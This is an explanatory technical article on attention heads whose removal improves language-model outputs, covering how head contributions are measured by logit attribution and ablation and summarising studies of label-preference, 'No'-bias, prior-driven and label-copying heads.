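# Attention heads that degrade model outputs and how causal ablation identifies them

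## How an attention head affects the output and how its removal is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Attention heads do part of this computation. They are small units that run in parallel within each layer and carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, while large current models have thousands.

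A researcher can switch off one head in a trained model, leave all other weights unchanged, and rerun the same test. Removing most heads barely changes the score, removing a few lowers it sharply, and removing some raises it. Since 2019, researchers have seen such increases in translation systems, text classifiers and chat models. The increases are puzzling because training adjusts every head's weights to improve the model's predictions.

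### How a head forms its output

The model holds a vector for every token position, which at first encodes only the token and its place in the text. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to the vector, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately, adds its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers only add to this sum, a later component can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this.

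The contribution of one head at position $i$ begins with its attention weights. The head turns the vector at position $i$ into a query, $W_Q x_i$, and the vector at every position $j$ up to $i$ into a key, $W_K x_j$. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two match. Softmax, which exponentiates the matches and divides each by the total, converts them into positive weights that sum to one:

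$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, 64 in GPT-2 small. (The model also normalises the stream before each layer reads it, a detail that the formula omits.)

Next, the head computes a value vector for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and takes the average of these vectors weighted by attention, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. If 90% of the weight falls on the word "Mary", $r_i$ is close to the value vector of "Mary". The head then multiplies $r_i$, which has 64 numbers, by a matrix $W_O^h$ to get a vector of 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream at position $i$. The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from, while the product $W_O^h W_V$, which is fixed after training, determines what information from those positions is added to the stream.

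Most programs carry out the last step for all heads at once. They join the twelve short vectors end to end and multiply the result by a single large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this amounts to cutting $W_O$ into twelve slices, one per head, and adding up the products:

$$W_O\,[r^1; r^2; \dots; r^{12}] = \sum_{h} W_O^h r^h$$

Each head contributes a separate term, so deleting one term leaves the other heads in the same layer unchanged. The deletion must happen before multiplication by $W_O$, which mixes the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized block of numbers after this multiplication, which removes a little of every head rather than all of one. On GPT-2 small, the faulty and correct procedures identified entirely different heads as the five most important.

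### From the residual stream to an answer

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector once more. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift, though many newer models skip the subtraction. It then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_y$ with the normalised vector is the logit of $y$, its raw score. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

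The final stream is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products. If one ignores the normalisation, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does in its derivation, the logit therefore splits into one term per component:

$$z_y \approx u_y\cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{h} u_y\cdot W_O^h r^h + \sum_{\ell} u_y\cdot m^{\ell}$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, $m^{\ell}$ is the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and the sum over $h$ now runs over the heads of all layers. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. The term $u_y\cdot W_O^h r^h$ is one head's push on answer $y$. To find out whether the head favours the correct answer $c$ over a wrong answer $w$, one takes the difference, $(u_c - u_w)\cdot W_O^h r^h$. A positive number means that the head pushes towards the correct answer, and a negative number that it pushes towards the wrong one. Since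 $r^h$ is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, the push splits further by source token, an extension that *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses to measure how much each group of input tokens contributes through a head.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) compared the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small with unembedding vectors. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". In the late layers, they found heads that attend to a name and raise its logit. The more attention such a head paid to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Two other heads also attended to names but lowered their logits.

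Lowering an answer's logit can help or harm the output, depending on which answer it is. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a head in a model that places digits in the cells of a grid. When a digit is already in a column, the head lowers that digit's logit for the whole column, which rules out wrong answers. When the digit is missing, the head raises its logit.

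Direct logit attribution is quick because it doesn't need a second run of the model, but it is an approximation. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the entire stream, so removing one head slightly rescales every other contribution. One remedy is to replace the normalisation with its best linear approximation at the current point. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives its score from that linear version, then simplifies it further by omitting the rescaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the contributions estimated by direct logit attribution with the direct effects measured by ablation. In the original model, the two differed by about half the size of the true effect, averaged over heads (49%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%). The error was exactly zero after the researchers fine-tuned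 the model to work without the normalisation and removed it.

Direct logit attribution also misses a head's effects through later layers. A head in layer 3 changes the residual stream that layers 4 to 12 read, which changes their outputs. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that although the stream is a sum of contributions, altering one contribution changes all later ones in non-linear ways, so the sum cannot be used to predict what an intervention will do. Researchers therefore separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later components. Direct logit attribution estimates only the direct effect, so measuring the total effect requires intervening on the head and running the model again.

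### Ablation, patching and the measures

Inspecting attention weights is no substitute for intervening on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how early work treated the weights as explanations. Several studies in 2019 then showed that attention patterns could be changed drastically while leaving the predictions intact, and interventions became the standard of evidence.

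Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value and measures what changes. The value may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input, and the choice affects the result. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, one about where the Colosseum is and one about where the Louvre is. When activations from the Louvre run are patched into the Colosseum run, changes in the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" show which parts of the model handle the landmark, without picking out the parts that handle English grammar.

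Experimenters need a metric for whether removing a head makes the output better or worse, and several are in use. Suppose a model is asked which weighs more, a litre of mercury or a litre of water. Suppose also that one head contributes −0.3 to the logit of "mercury", the correct answer, and +0.4 to the logit of "water", and that removing the head changes neither the later layers' contributions nor the final scaling.

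| | Head in place | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "mercury" (correct) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Logit of "water" (wrong) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Probability of "mercury" | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Highest score on correct answer | no | yes |
| Log loss | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The margin, also called the logit difference, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Removing the head raises the margin by 0.7, which is exactly the size of the effect that direct logit attribution would measure. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer has the highest logit. On a single question, accuracy is either 0 or 1, and here it changes from 0 to 1 because the margin rises above zero.

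Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. With two options and a margin of $m$, it equals $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. A margin of +5 gives a loss of 0.007, whereas a margin of −5 gives a loss of about 5, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, while log loss also depends on its size, so the two can move in opposite directions over a test set.

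Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right over many questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.57, and 33 of those answers (55%) are right. On the other 40 it gives a probability of 0.90, and 30 (75%) are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.072. Most of the error comes from the model's overconfidence in the second group. Removing a head can change ECE even if no answer changes.

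With a full vocabulary rather than two options, the margin depends on which wrong answer's logit is subtracted. For their sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. A margin of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to other words. An experimenter can ignore those words when studying how the model chooses between the names, but not when measuring how often it would produce the right one.

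Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and they trust the margin most when the measures disagree. The margin is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit to it is credited with one unit regardless of what the other components do. By contrast, the same two-logit increase can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. But the margin can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell while the correct answer's did not rise, so they suggest checking the individual logits too.

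Accuracy can also fail to show a head's effect when it starts near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's small addition problems correctly and completed 99.5% of a simple copying task, so removing a head could not lower accuracy on the first task and could barely raise it on the second. Removals still changed the log probability of the right answer on both tasks.

### What counts as a harmful head

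Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, give the comparison a formal shape. Let $M$ be a model, $S$ a small set of its heads, and $M_{\setminus S}$ the same model with the outputs of those heads set to zero at every position, before the output projection. For a task $T$ with test questions $D$, the gain from ablation is

$$\Delta_{T,D}(S) = \mathrm{Acc}_{T,D}(M_{\setminus S}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{T,D}(M)$$

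They call $S$ beneficial if the gain is positive, meaning that removing $S$ helps. The gain depends on the task, the measure (here accuracy) and the ablation (here zeroing). Similarly, a head is harmful if removing it with a stated ablation improves a stated measure on a stated task.

The term has no meaning without those three specifications. The head in the mercury example is harmful on that question, but the same push would help on a question whose right answer is "water". The two heads that lower the logits of names in GPT-2 small count as harmful if the measure is the average margin between the two names, because patching their direct route to the logits raises that margin. This result doesn't show whether they are harmful when the measure is log loss on ordinary text.

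### How the effect came to light

The first clear reports of heads that degrade a model's output date from 2019 and came from research on a different question. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested whether transformers need so many heads. They multiplied the output of one head at a time by zero in two trained models and scored the result. One model was an English-to-French translation model with six layers of 16 heads in each of its attention mechanisms. The other was BERT, an early text-analysis model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

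The translation model's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. BLEU measures how far the model's output shares word sequences with human translations, and the intact model scored 36.05. Removing one head at a time changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) in only eight cases, and in four of them the score rose, by 0.15 to 0.24. In BERT, too, removing a single head usually changed accuracy little and sometimes raised it.

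These gains are small. If no head mattered, 96 tests at the 1% level would still yield about one significant result, so eight is more than chance would explain, though any one of the four gains might not appear again in a retest. Michel and colleagues also tested both models on a second dataset from a different domain. The effects of removing each head correlated at more than 0.5 between the two datasets, which is evidence of a real and partly stable pattern. They concluded that most heads are redundant when the rest of the model is present. They noted that the gains were surprising but did not explain them.

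A second paper from the same year, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), reached a similar result with a different ablation. The ablation made a head give every token the same attention, so the head still passed on an average of the values but no longer selected among them. On every task in the study, disabling some heads improved performance. On two of the tasks, MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and RTE (recognising entailment), disabling a random head helped on average, and so did disabling all 12 heads of some layers. The improvement from disabling random heads is evidence against blaming particular heads, and suggests that the problem may lie in how the model as a whole fits the task.

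Both of these older papers studied models that are small by present standards, and BERT does not generate text. The effect has since appeared in larger models that do. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a small number of selected heads raised accuracy on code-completion tasks in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy collapsed when more than roughly 100 to 400 heads were zeroed, depending on the task and on how the heads were chosen.

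Nguyen and colleagues tested three chat models of about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, code, and two language tasks. For each model and task, they used one set of questions to choose at most three heads and another to measure the effect of removing them. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Most of the other gains were below three points.

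Harmful heads are surprising because training adjusts the weights of each head. Suppose a head's output is multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is removed. Training can produce the same effect as lowering this factor by shrinking the numbers in that head's slice of $W_O$. If a slight reduction lowered the log loss averaged over the training data, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, should already have made it. There must therefore be some reason harmful heads persist that this argument leaves out.

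Researchers have proposed four explanations for why training would leave in place a head whose removal improves the output. Some heads may push a fixed preference or draw on the wrong source of information. Some may restrain overconfident predictions, which worsens answers to certain questions. Training on conflicting tasks may produce heads that help with one task and harm another. The harm may also depend on the other heads and on the input. Different explanations may hold for different heads.

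## The view that some heads push a fixed preference or the wrong source of information

Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text, and a test of one skill can differ from that text. A head that improves the average prediction may therefore worsen the answers on the test. This is the simplest explanation for why harmful heads remain even though training adjusts every weight, because it doesn't require training to have failed.

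Consider a model that must label film reviews "positive" or "negative". By Bayes' rule, the ideal margin between the two labels for a review $x$ is a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid x)}{P(\text{neg}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{pos})}{P(x\mid \text{neg})}+\log\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}$$

The term with $P(x\mid\text{pos})$ is the evidence in the review. The final term is the prior, which is the model's preference before it takes the review into account. If "positive" is three times as common as "negative" in the training text, the prior is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a head that adds 1.1 to the margin on every review lowers the loss. But on a test with equal numbers of both labels, the prior should be zero. There, a negative review with evidence of −0.8 gets a margin of +0.3, and the model answers "positive". Removing the head returns the margin to −0.8, so the model correctly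 answers "negative".

A head whose push varies with the input can also do harm if the push depends on something irrelevant to the task, such as which example came last in the prompt, a false label in the prompt, or a fact from training that the prompt overrides. These are reasonable clues in ordinary text, where patterns tend to continue and known facts tend to hold.

To show that a head is harmful for this reason, a researcher needs evidence that it pushes towards an answer whether or not that answer is correct, and that removing it raises accuracy more than removing random heads does. Direct logit attribution can show the push, but only ablation with a matched control can show that removal helps.

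### Preference among answer labels

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads in Llama-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They used in-context learning, giving the model prompts with one labelled example per class followed by a new item to label. Its accuracy varied by 8 to 26 percentage points with the choice of examples, their order and the wording of the prompt, none of which should matter.

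They traced part of this instability to head 29 in layer 16. They tested 40 new reviews, using prompts that each contained one positive and one negative review as examples. Head 29 gave much more attention to the label of whichever example came last, whatever the correct answer was. When they reversed the examples, its attention moved to the new last example, and the label logits in its output were skewed accordingly. Its push therefore changes with the order of the examples but doesn't respond to the review that the model has to label.

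Head 19 in the same layer gave the two examples nearly equal attention on average, but on individual reviews it usually gave more to the example whose label matched the correct answer. Choosing the label that this head attended to most would have classified 35 of the 40 reviews correctly.

In multiple-choice science questions, Zhou and colleagues found a head that favoured the first option regardless of which option was correct, even after they reordered the options. They also found a preference for the letter "A" in the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_i m_i v_i$, and the input determines only the weights $m_i$. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix therefore shows which tokens it favours without running the model on any input. Since the first option is usually labelled "A", the head and the MLP vectors push towards the same answer.

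The MLP vectors also favoured "positive" over "negative" and, more strongly, "good" over "bad", but they favoured "disappointed" over "satisfied". The model's predictions without examples followed the same pattern for all three pairs of labels. This is evidence of a prior stored in the weights, although three pairs are few and the comparison is only a correlation.

To find biased components automatically, Zhou and colleagues applied direct logit attribution, without the final normalisation, to each head's output at the last position. They classed a head as biased if it met three criteria over a sample of items:

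- Relatedness: the head's contributions to the label logits have a high sum, so its output has to do with the labels.
- Bias: the contributions are unequal, so the head favours some labels over others.
- Low variance: the contributions hardly change from item to item. The measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the labels with larger weights for labels that get larger contributions.

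Suppose a head adds 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 to the logit of "positive" on three reviews, and 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 to that of "negative". It favours "positive" by 2 each time, and the standard deviation is only about 3% of the mean for "positive" and 8% for "negative". The low-variance criterion selects heads like this one, whose effect on the labels is mostly a fixed offset that doesn't depend on the input. The criteria for MLP vectors are the same, except that they use the variance of the weight $m_i$.

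Each criterion needs a threshold. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds on 20 items per class, kept the one that made the average label logits most equal, and then masked the selected heads and MLP vectors. This procedure selects for balance rather than accuracy, and it needs labels only to ensure that every class is equally represented. An advantage is that it does not pick heads because their removal happened to raise the score. However, it assumes that the labels should be equally common, which would be wrong for a stream of reviews that are mostly positive.

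The results below are percentage accuracies for Llama-2 7B, averaged over five choices of examples. The averages for removing only heads or only MLP vectors are calculated from the twelve results.

| Dataset (task, number of labels) | Intact | Heads removed | MLP vectors removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2) | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| MR (film reviews, 2) | 89.4 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
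| SST-5 (film reviews, 5) | 47.0 | 52.7 | 47.1 | 53.8 |
| CR (product reviews, 2) | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| AGNews (news topics, 4) | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| TREC (question types, 6) | 72.9 | 80.7 | 73.0 | 80.8 |
| MNLI (entailment, 3) | 53.8 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| RTE (entailment, 2) | 66.2 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| WiC (word senses, 2) | 50.0 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects, 2) | 67.6 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
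| ARC (science questions, 4) | 51.9 | 53.0 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 4) | 41.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Average | 67.1 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 70.5 |

Removing heads alone raised accuracy on ten of the twelve datasets. Accuracy fell by a point on MNLI and by 0.05 points on CR. Most of the average gain came from TREC, SST-2 and SST-5, which gained between 5.7 and 7.8 points each. Removing MLP vectors helped less on average, but on SST-2 it helped as much as removing heads. Removing both raised accuracy on SST-2 by hardly more than removing either, so the two kinds of component seem to push the output in the same direction.

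If the removed components caused the instability, removing them should also make accuracy depend less on the choice of examples. This happened on SST-2, where the standard deviation of accuracy across the five choices fell from 6.0 to 0.6 points. Average accuracy for the larger Llama-2 13B rose from 72.5% to 75.5%, but more than two-fifths of that gain came from COPA, which has only 100 test questions and on which the intact model's accuracy varied widely.

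Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the same heads are biased across tasks. They removed one set of eight heads, including head 29 of layer 16, on six datasets. Accuracy rose on all six, from an average of 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% when they chose components for each prompt. Eight heads are less than 1% of the model's total, so a few heads account for much of the effect on these tasks.

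Another way to remove a label preference is to estimate it and subtract it from the model's output, leaving the heads alone. If the heads only added a constant to each label's logit, an accurate correction would work as well as removing them. Zhou and colleagues compared three such methods. The best raised the 7B model's average to 68.7%, an improvement about half as large as that from removing heads and MLP vectors. Either these methods estimate the preference imperfectly, or removing the components does more than cancel a constant, but the comparison doesn't show which.

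Zhou and colleagues combine direct logit attribution with ablation, but they don't compare their results with the effect of removing random heads. This comparison matters because removing random heads can also improve performance, as it did for BERT on RTE. In Llama-2, it might help by weakening the model's reliance on the examples. The gains on SST-2 and TREC are large enough that this is unlikely to explain them fully, but the 0.3-point gain on RTE from removing heads is no evidence that those heads are biased.

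### Heads that attend to "No"

A similar preference appears when a model has to answer yes or no. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned reasoning problems into questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" and gave them to four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models often answered "No" when the proposed answer was right. The pattern was not universal. On grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral answered "Yes" to only 16% of the correct answers, while Gemma did so for 84%.

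Yu and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in heads that attend more to the word "No" in the instruction than to the word "Yes". They defined a negative attention score for each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ on a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{NAS}^{\ell,h}_x=\sum_{i=L_I}^{L_x}\left(A_{i,\text{Yes}}+A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\,\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

Here $A_{i,\text{Yes}}$ and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ are the head's attention weights from position $i$ to the two words. The sum runs from the end of the instruction, $L_I$, to the end of the prompt, $L_x$. The logarithm is positive when "No" gets more attention and negative when "Yes" does. Multiplying by the sum in brackets gives more importance to heads that attend strongly to either word. With weights of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes", one position contributes 0.40 × ln 3, or 0.44. With weights of 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is the same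 but the contribution is only 0.04.

The score summed over all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "No" across 1,500 questions. The correlation ranged from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.63 for Gemma, so the score accounts for 13% to 40% of the variation in confidence. The 100 highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74% to 80% across questions on general knowledge, mathematics and logic, so these heads' preference for "No" does not depend much on the question.

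The score can be misleading as a measure of bias because it uses only attention weights. A head can attend to a word and lower that word's logit, as two name-reading heads in GPT-2 small do through copy suppression. A head that attends to "No" and suppresses it would have a high negative attention score even though it pushes the model towards "Yes". Direct logit attribution would distinguish this head from one that promotes "No".

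The researchers intervened on the heads by retraining them rather than removing them. They fine-tuned the query and key weights of up to 30 high-scoring heads, one at a time, on questions that the model had got wrong and whose right answer was "Yes". They stopped when the score fell below a threshold, to avoid creating a preference for "Yes". Mistral then recognised 78% of the correct answers to the mathematics problems, up from 16%. Its accuracy on these problems rose only from 50.1% to 51.2%, because it also accepted many more wrong answers.

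Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose in 14 and fell in 6, and the largest rise was 5.8 points. Mistral's expected calibration error fell on all five datasets. Fine-tuning randomly chosen heads worked less well, which supports the choice of heads. But training a head to favour "Yes" could offset a bias that arises elsewhere in the model, so the experiment doesn't establish that those heads caused the bias. Some variants of the method also made the answers more balanced even though the negative attention score rose, so a higher score doesn't always mean more bias.

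A later paper from the same group asked when the bias occurs. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes-or-no questions with the same questions in the form of a choice between two statements. For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on items whose answer is "Yes" from the accuracy on items whose answer is "No". They called this difference $\Delta$ and defined the negative bias score as

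$$\mathrm{NBS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}}-\Delta_{\text{choice}}\right)$$

If a model gets 80% of the "No" items and 50% of the "Yes" items right in the yes-or-no format, $\Delta$ is 0.30. If it gets 70% and 66% right when choosing between statements, $\Delta$ is 0.04, and the score is 0.13. Subtracting the second $\Delta$ from the first removes any tendency to reject a claim's content, which would affect both formats, and leaves the tendency to produce the word "No".

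Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models on seven datasets. They first questioned each model to sort the items by whether it knew the answer, had a wrong belief about it, or lacked the knowledge to answer. The bias was strongest where the model lacked the knowledge. In that group, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 model-dataset pairs.

Supplying a passage with the relevant facts reduced the bias, and allowing the model to reply that a question was unanswerable usually did too. When Qwen had that option on yes-or-no questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, it withdrew about 94% of its "No" answers but only 30% to 46% of its "Yes" answers. Asking the models to reason step by step usually made the bias worse. Labelling the two answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" and asking for a letter reduced the bias in every model except Mistral.

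A constant push towards "No" would still produce a bias that depends on what the model knows, as in these results. If a head adds 0.5 towards "No" on every question, it doesn't change the answer when knowledge contributes 3 towards "Yes", but it decides the answer when knowledge contributes nothing. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is harder to explain with a constant, because the instruction and the two candidate words stay the same while the bias grows. Song and colleagues found that the attention scores broadly followed the bias. Supplying facts lowered the scores more than step-by-step reasoning did. The option to call a question unanswerable lowered them in Llama and Qwen but raised them in Mistral, where the bias also rose. This suggests that the attention to "No" varies with the prompt, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers removed no heads.

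### Stored knowledge and irrelevant content

A head can also push towards a wrong answer by recalling something the model learned in training. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that some heads recall knowledge stored in the weights and others retrieve information from the prompt. Suppose a prompt names a company's new chief executive, but the training text named the previous one. A head that recalls the old name pushes towards the wrong answer. If the prompt instead contains an error about a well-known fact, the same head pushes towards the right answer. What each kind of head promotes depends on the question, and neither kind is harmful on all prompts.

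Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied a more basic kind of stored knowledge, which is how common an answer is. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 tasks with a single correct answer. In one, the model had to decode a word by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. For "jogjefm", it correctly decoded every letter of "infidel" but then wrote "infield". In another, it had to count identical letters. It was often right when the count was a multiple of ten and scored 0% for most other counts.

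They used the logit lens to locate this preference. It multiplies the residual stream after a given layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. They estimated the prior by asking the model to guess the decoded word before it had seen the coded one. They then compared how the prior ranked candidate words with how the logit lens ranked them at each layer once the model had the coded word. Most layers showed a significant correlation on either nearly all questions or almost none, so the prior is visible at some depths and not at others. However, a layer contains an MLP and many heads, and the residual stream after it also carries everything that earlier layers added, so the result doesn't tie the prior to any particular head.

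The model improved when Zhang and colleagues made it rely less on the prior. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% on forming acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on decoding. Fine-tuning a single layer helped more, and with the best layer accuracy reached 72.3% on counting and over 99% on the other two tasks, although none of the test answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model made more mistakes on longer sequences and no longer did better on multiples of ten. It gained less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is common enough for a prior to matter much. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can teach a new skill as well as uncover an existing one, but adding the sentence to the prompt improved accuracy without any training.

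The researchers also tried simpler ways to remove the prior, and the results bear on whether it is a fixed push. When they deleted the direction that corresponds to token frequency from the residual stream, accuracy rose to 19.8% on counting but fell to 6.7% on acronyms. When they shifted the stream along a direction that earlier research had linked to the choice between stored knowledge and context, accuracy was 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. They regarded both attempts as failures. If the prior were a constant vector along either direction, deleting or offsetting it should have helped on both tasks. Its influence on these tasks seems to depend on the input in a more complicated way.

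Heads may also do harm by responding to details of the input that should not affect the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested the effect of such details with everyday reasoning problems. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. The answer is still north, and it would be the same for a mountain or a city. Yet people and models were both more accurate when the object was distant. In another problem, a drink or dish stands on a table and Ali turns on the stove. 79% of people correctly answered that coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave the same answer for stew.

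The researchers used activation patching to sort the heads of Gemma 4 12B. They replaced each head's output with its output from an altered version of the problem and measured the change in the margin. Some versions changed an irrelevant detail, such as "mountain" for "painting", and others changed a detail that altered the answer, such as "south" for "north". They classed a head as content-sensitive if the irrelevant changes had the larger effect, and as abstraction-sensitive if the relevant changes did.

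When Studdiford and Lupyan set the outputs of the model's content-sensitive heads to zero, the model reasoned worse. Its answers matched people's less well, and the average margin of the correct answer fell by more than when they removed the same number of random heads. (They call this average "accuracy", but it is not the share of correct answers.) Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match with people by less than removing random ones. The finding about the match with people also held across 15 models.

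The experiment is therefore a reason not to infer that a head is harmful from the kind of information it uses. A content-sensitive head's effect on the output varies with the input, partly for reasons irrelevant to the problem, but the model still does better with the head than without it. Such a head may supply the associations that make most everyday problems easy, such as that a glass breaks when it falls, as well as those that mislead the model in a few cases.

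### False examples copied from the prompt

The clearest case of heads that use the wrong source involves prompts with wrongly labelled examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labelled examples before each question, using 14 text-classification datasets. They labelled every example correctly in some prompts and swapped the labels consistently in others, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and the reverse. With 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were swapped. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often as it did without examples, so its errors were not random.

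Their measure of accuracy rules out a fixed label preference as the cause of the lost accuracy. On tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. A head that adds a constant to the logit of "positive" raises that label's probability on every item and raises the median with it, so the constant doesn't change which answers count as correct. The loss must come from an effect that differs between items.

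Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's answer at different layers. In early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and swapped labels. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged around layers 13 and 14 for nearly all datasets, after which accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped ones. When the labels were swapped, reading the answer after layer 16 gave better results than running the complete model on all but one dataset, apparently because the model had formed the right answer midway and then replaced it.

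Later heads and later MLPs could both be responsible, so the researchers set each to zero separately. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels | Complete model | Late heads zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, swapped | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL, swapped | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
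| GPT-NeoX, swapped | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, zeroing the late heads recovered 10 points, as much as zeroing the entire late layers, while zeroing the late MLPs recovered less than one. The same pattern was weaker in GPT2-XL. Zeroing the late heads brought no improvement in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models with 20 billion parameters. The evidence that attention heads cause copied errors is therefore strong for GPT-J but does not extend to every model.

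Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads. Earlier research had described induction heads, which find a previous passage that resembles the current one and promote whatever followed it. A head of this kind could find earlier examples of the same class as the new item and promote their label, whether or not the label is true. The researchers measured this behaviour with a prefix-matching score:

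$$\mathrm{PM}^h=\sum_{i:\,\text{same class}}A^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{c-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}}A^h(x,y_i)$$

Here $A^h(x,y_i)$ is head $h$'s attention from the new item $x$ to the label of example $i$, and $c$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on labels of the same class as $x$ and a total of 0.1 on the others scores 0.5 − 0.1/2 = 0.45. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equally common classes scores zero.

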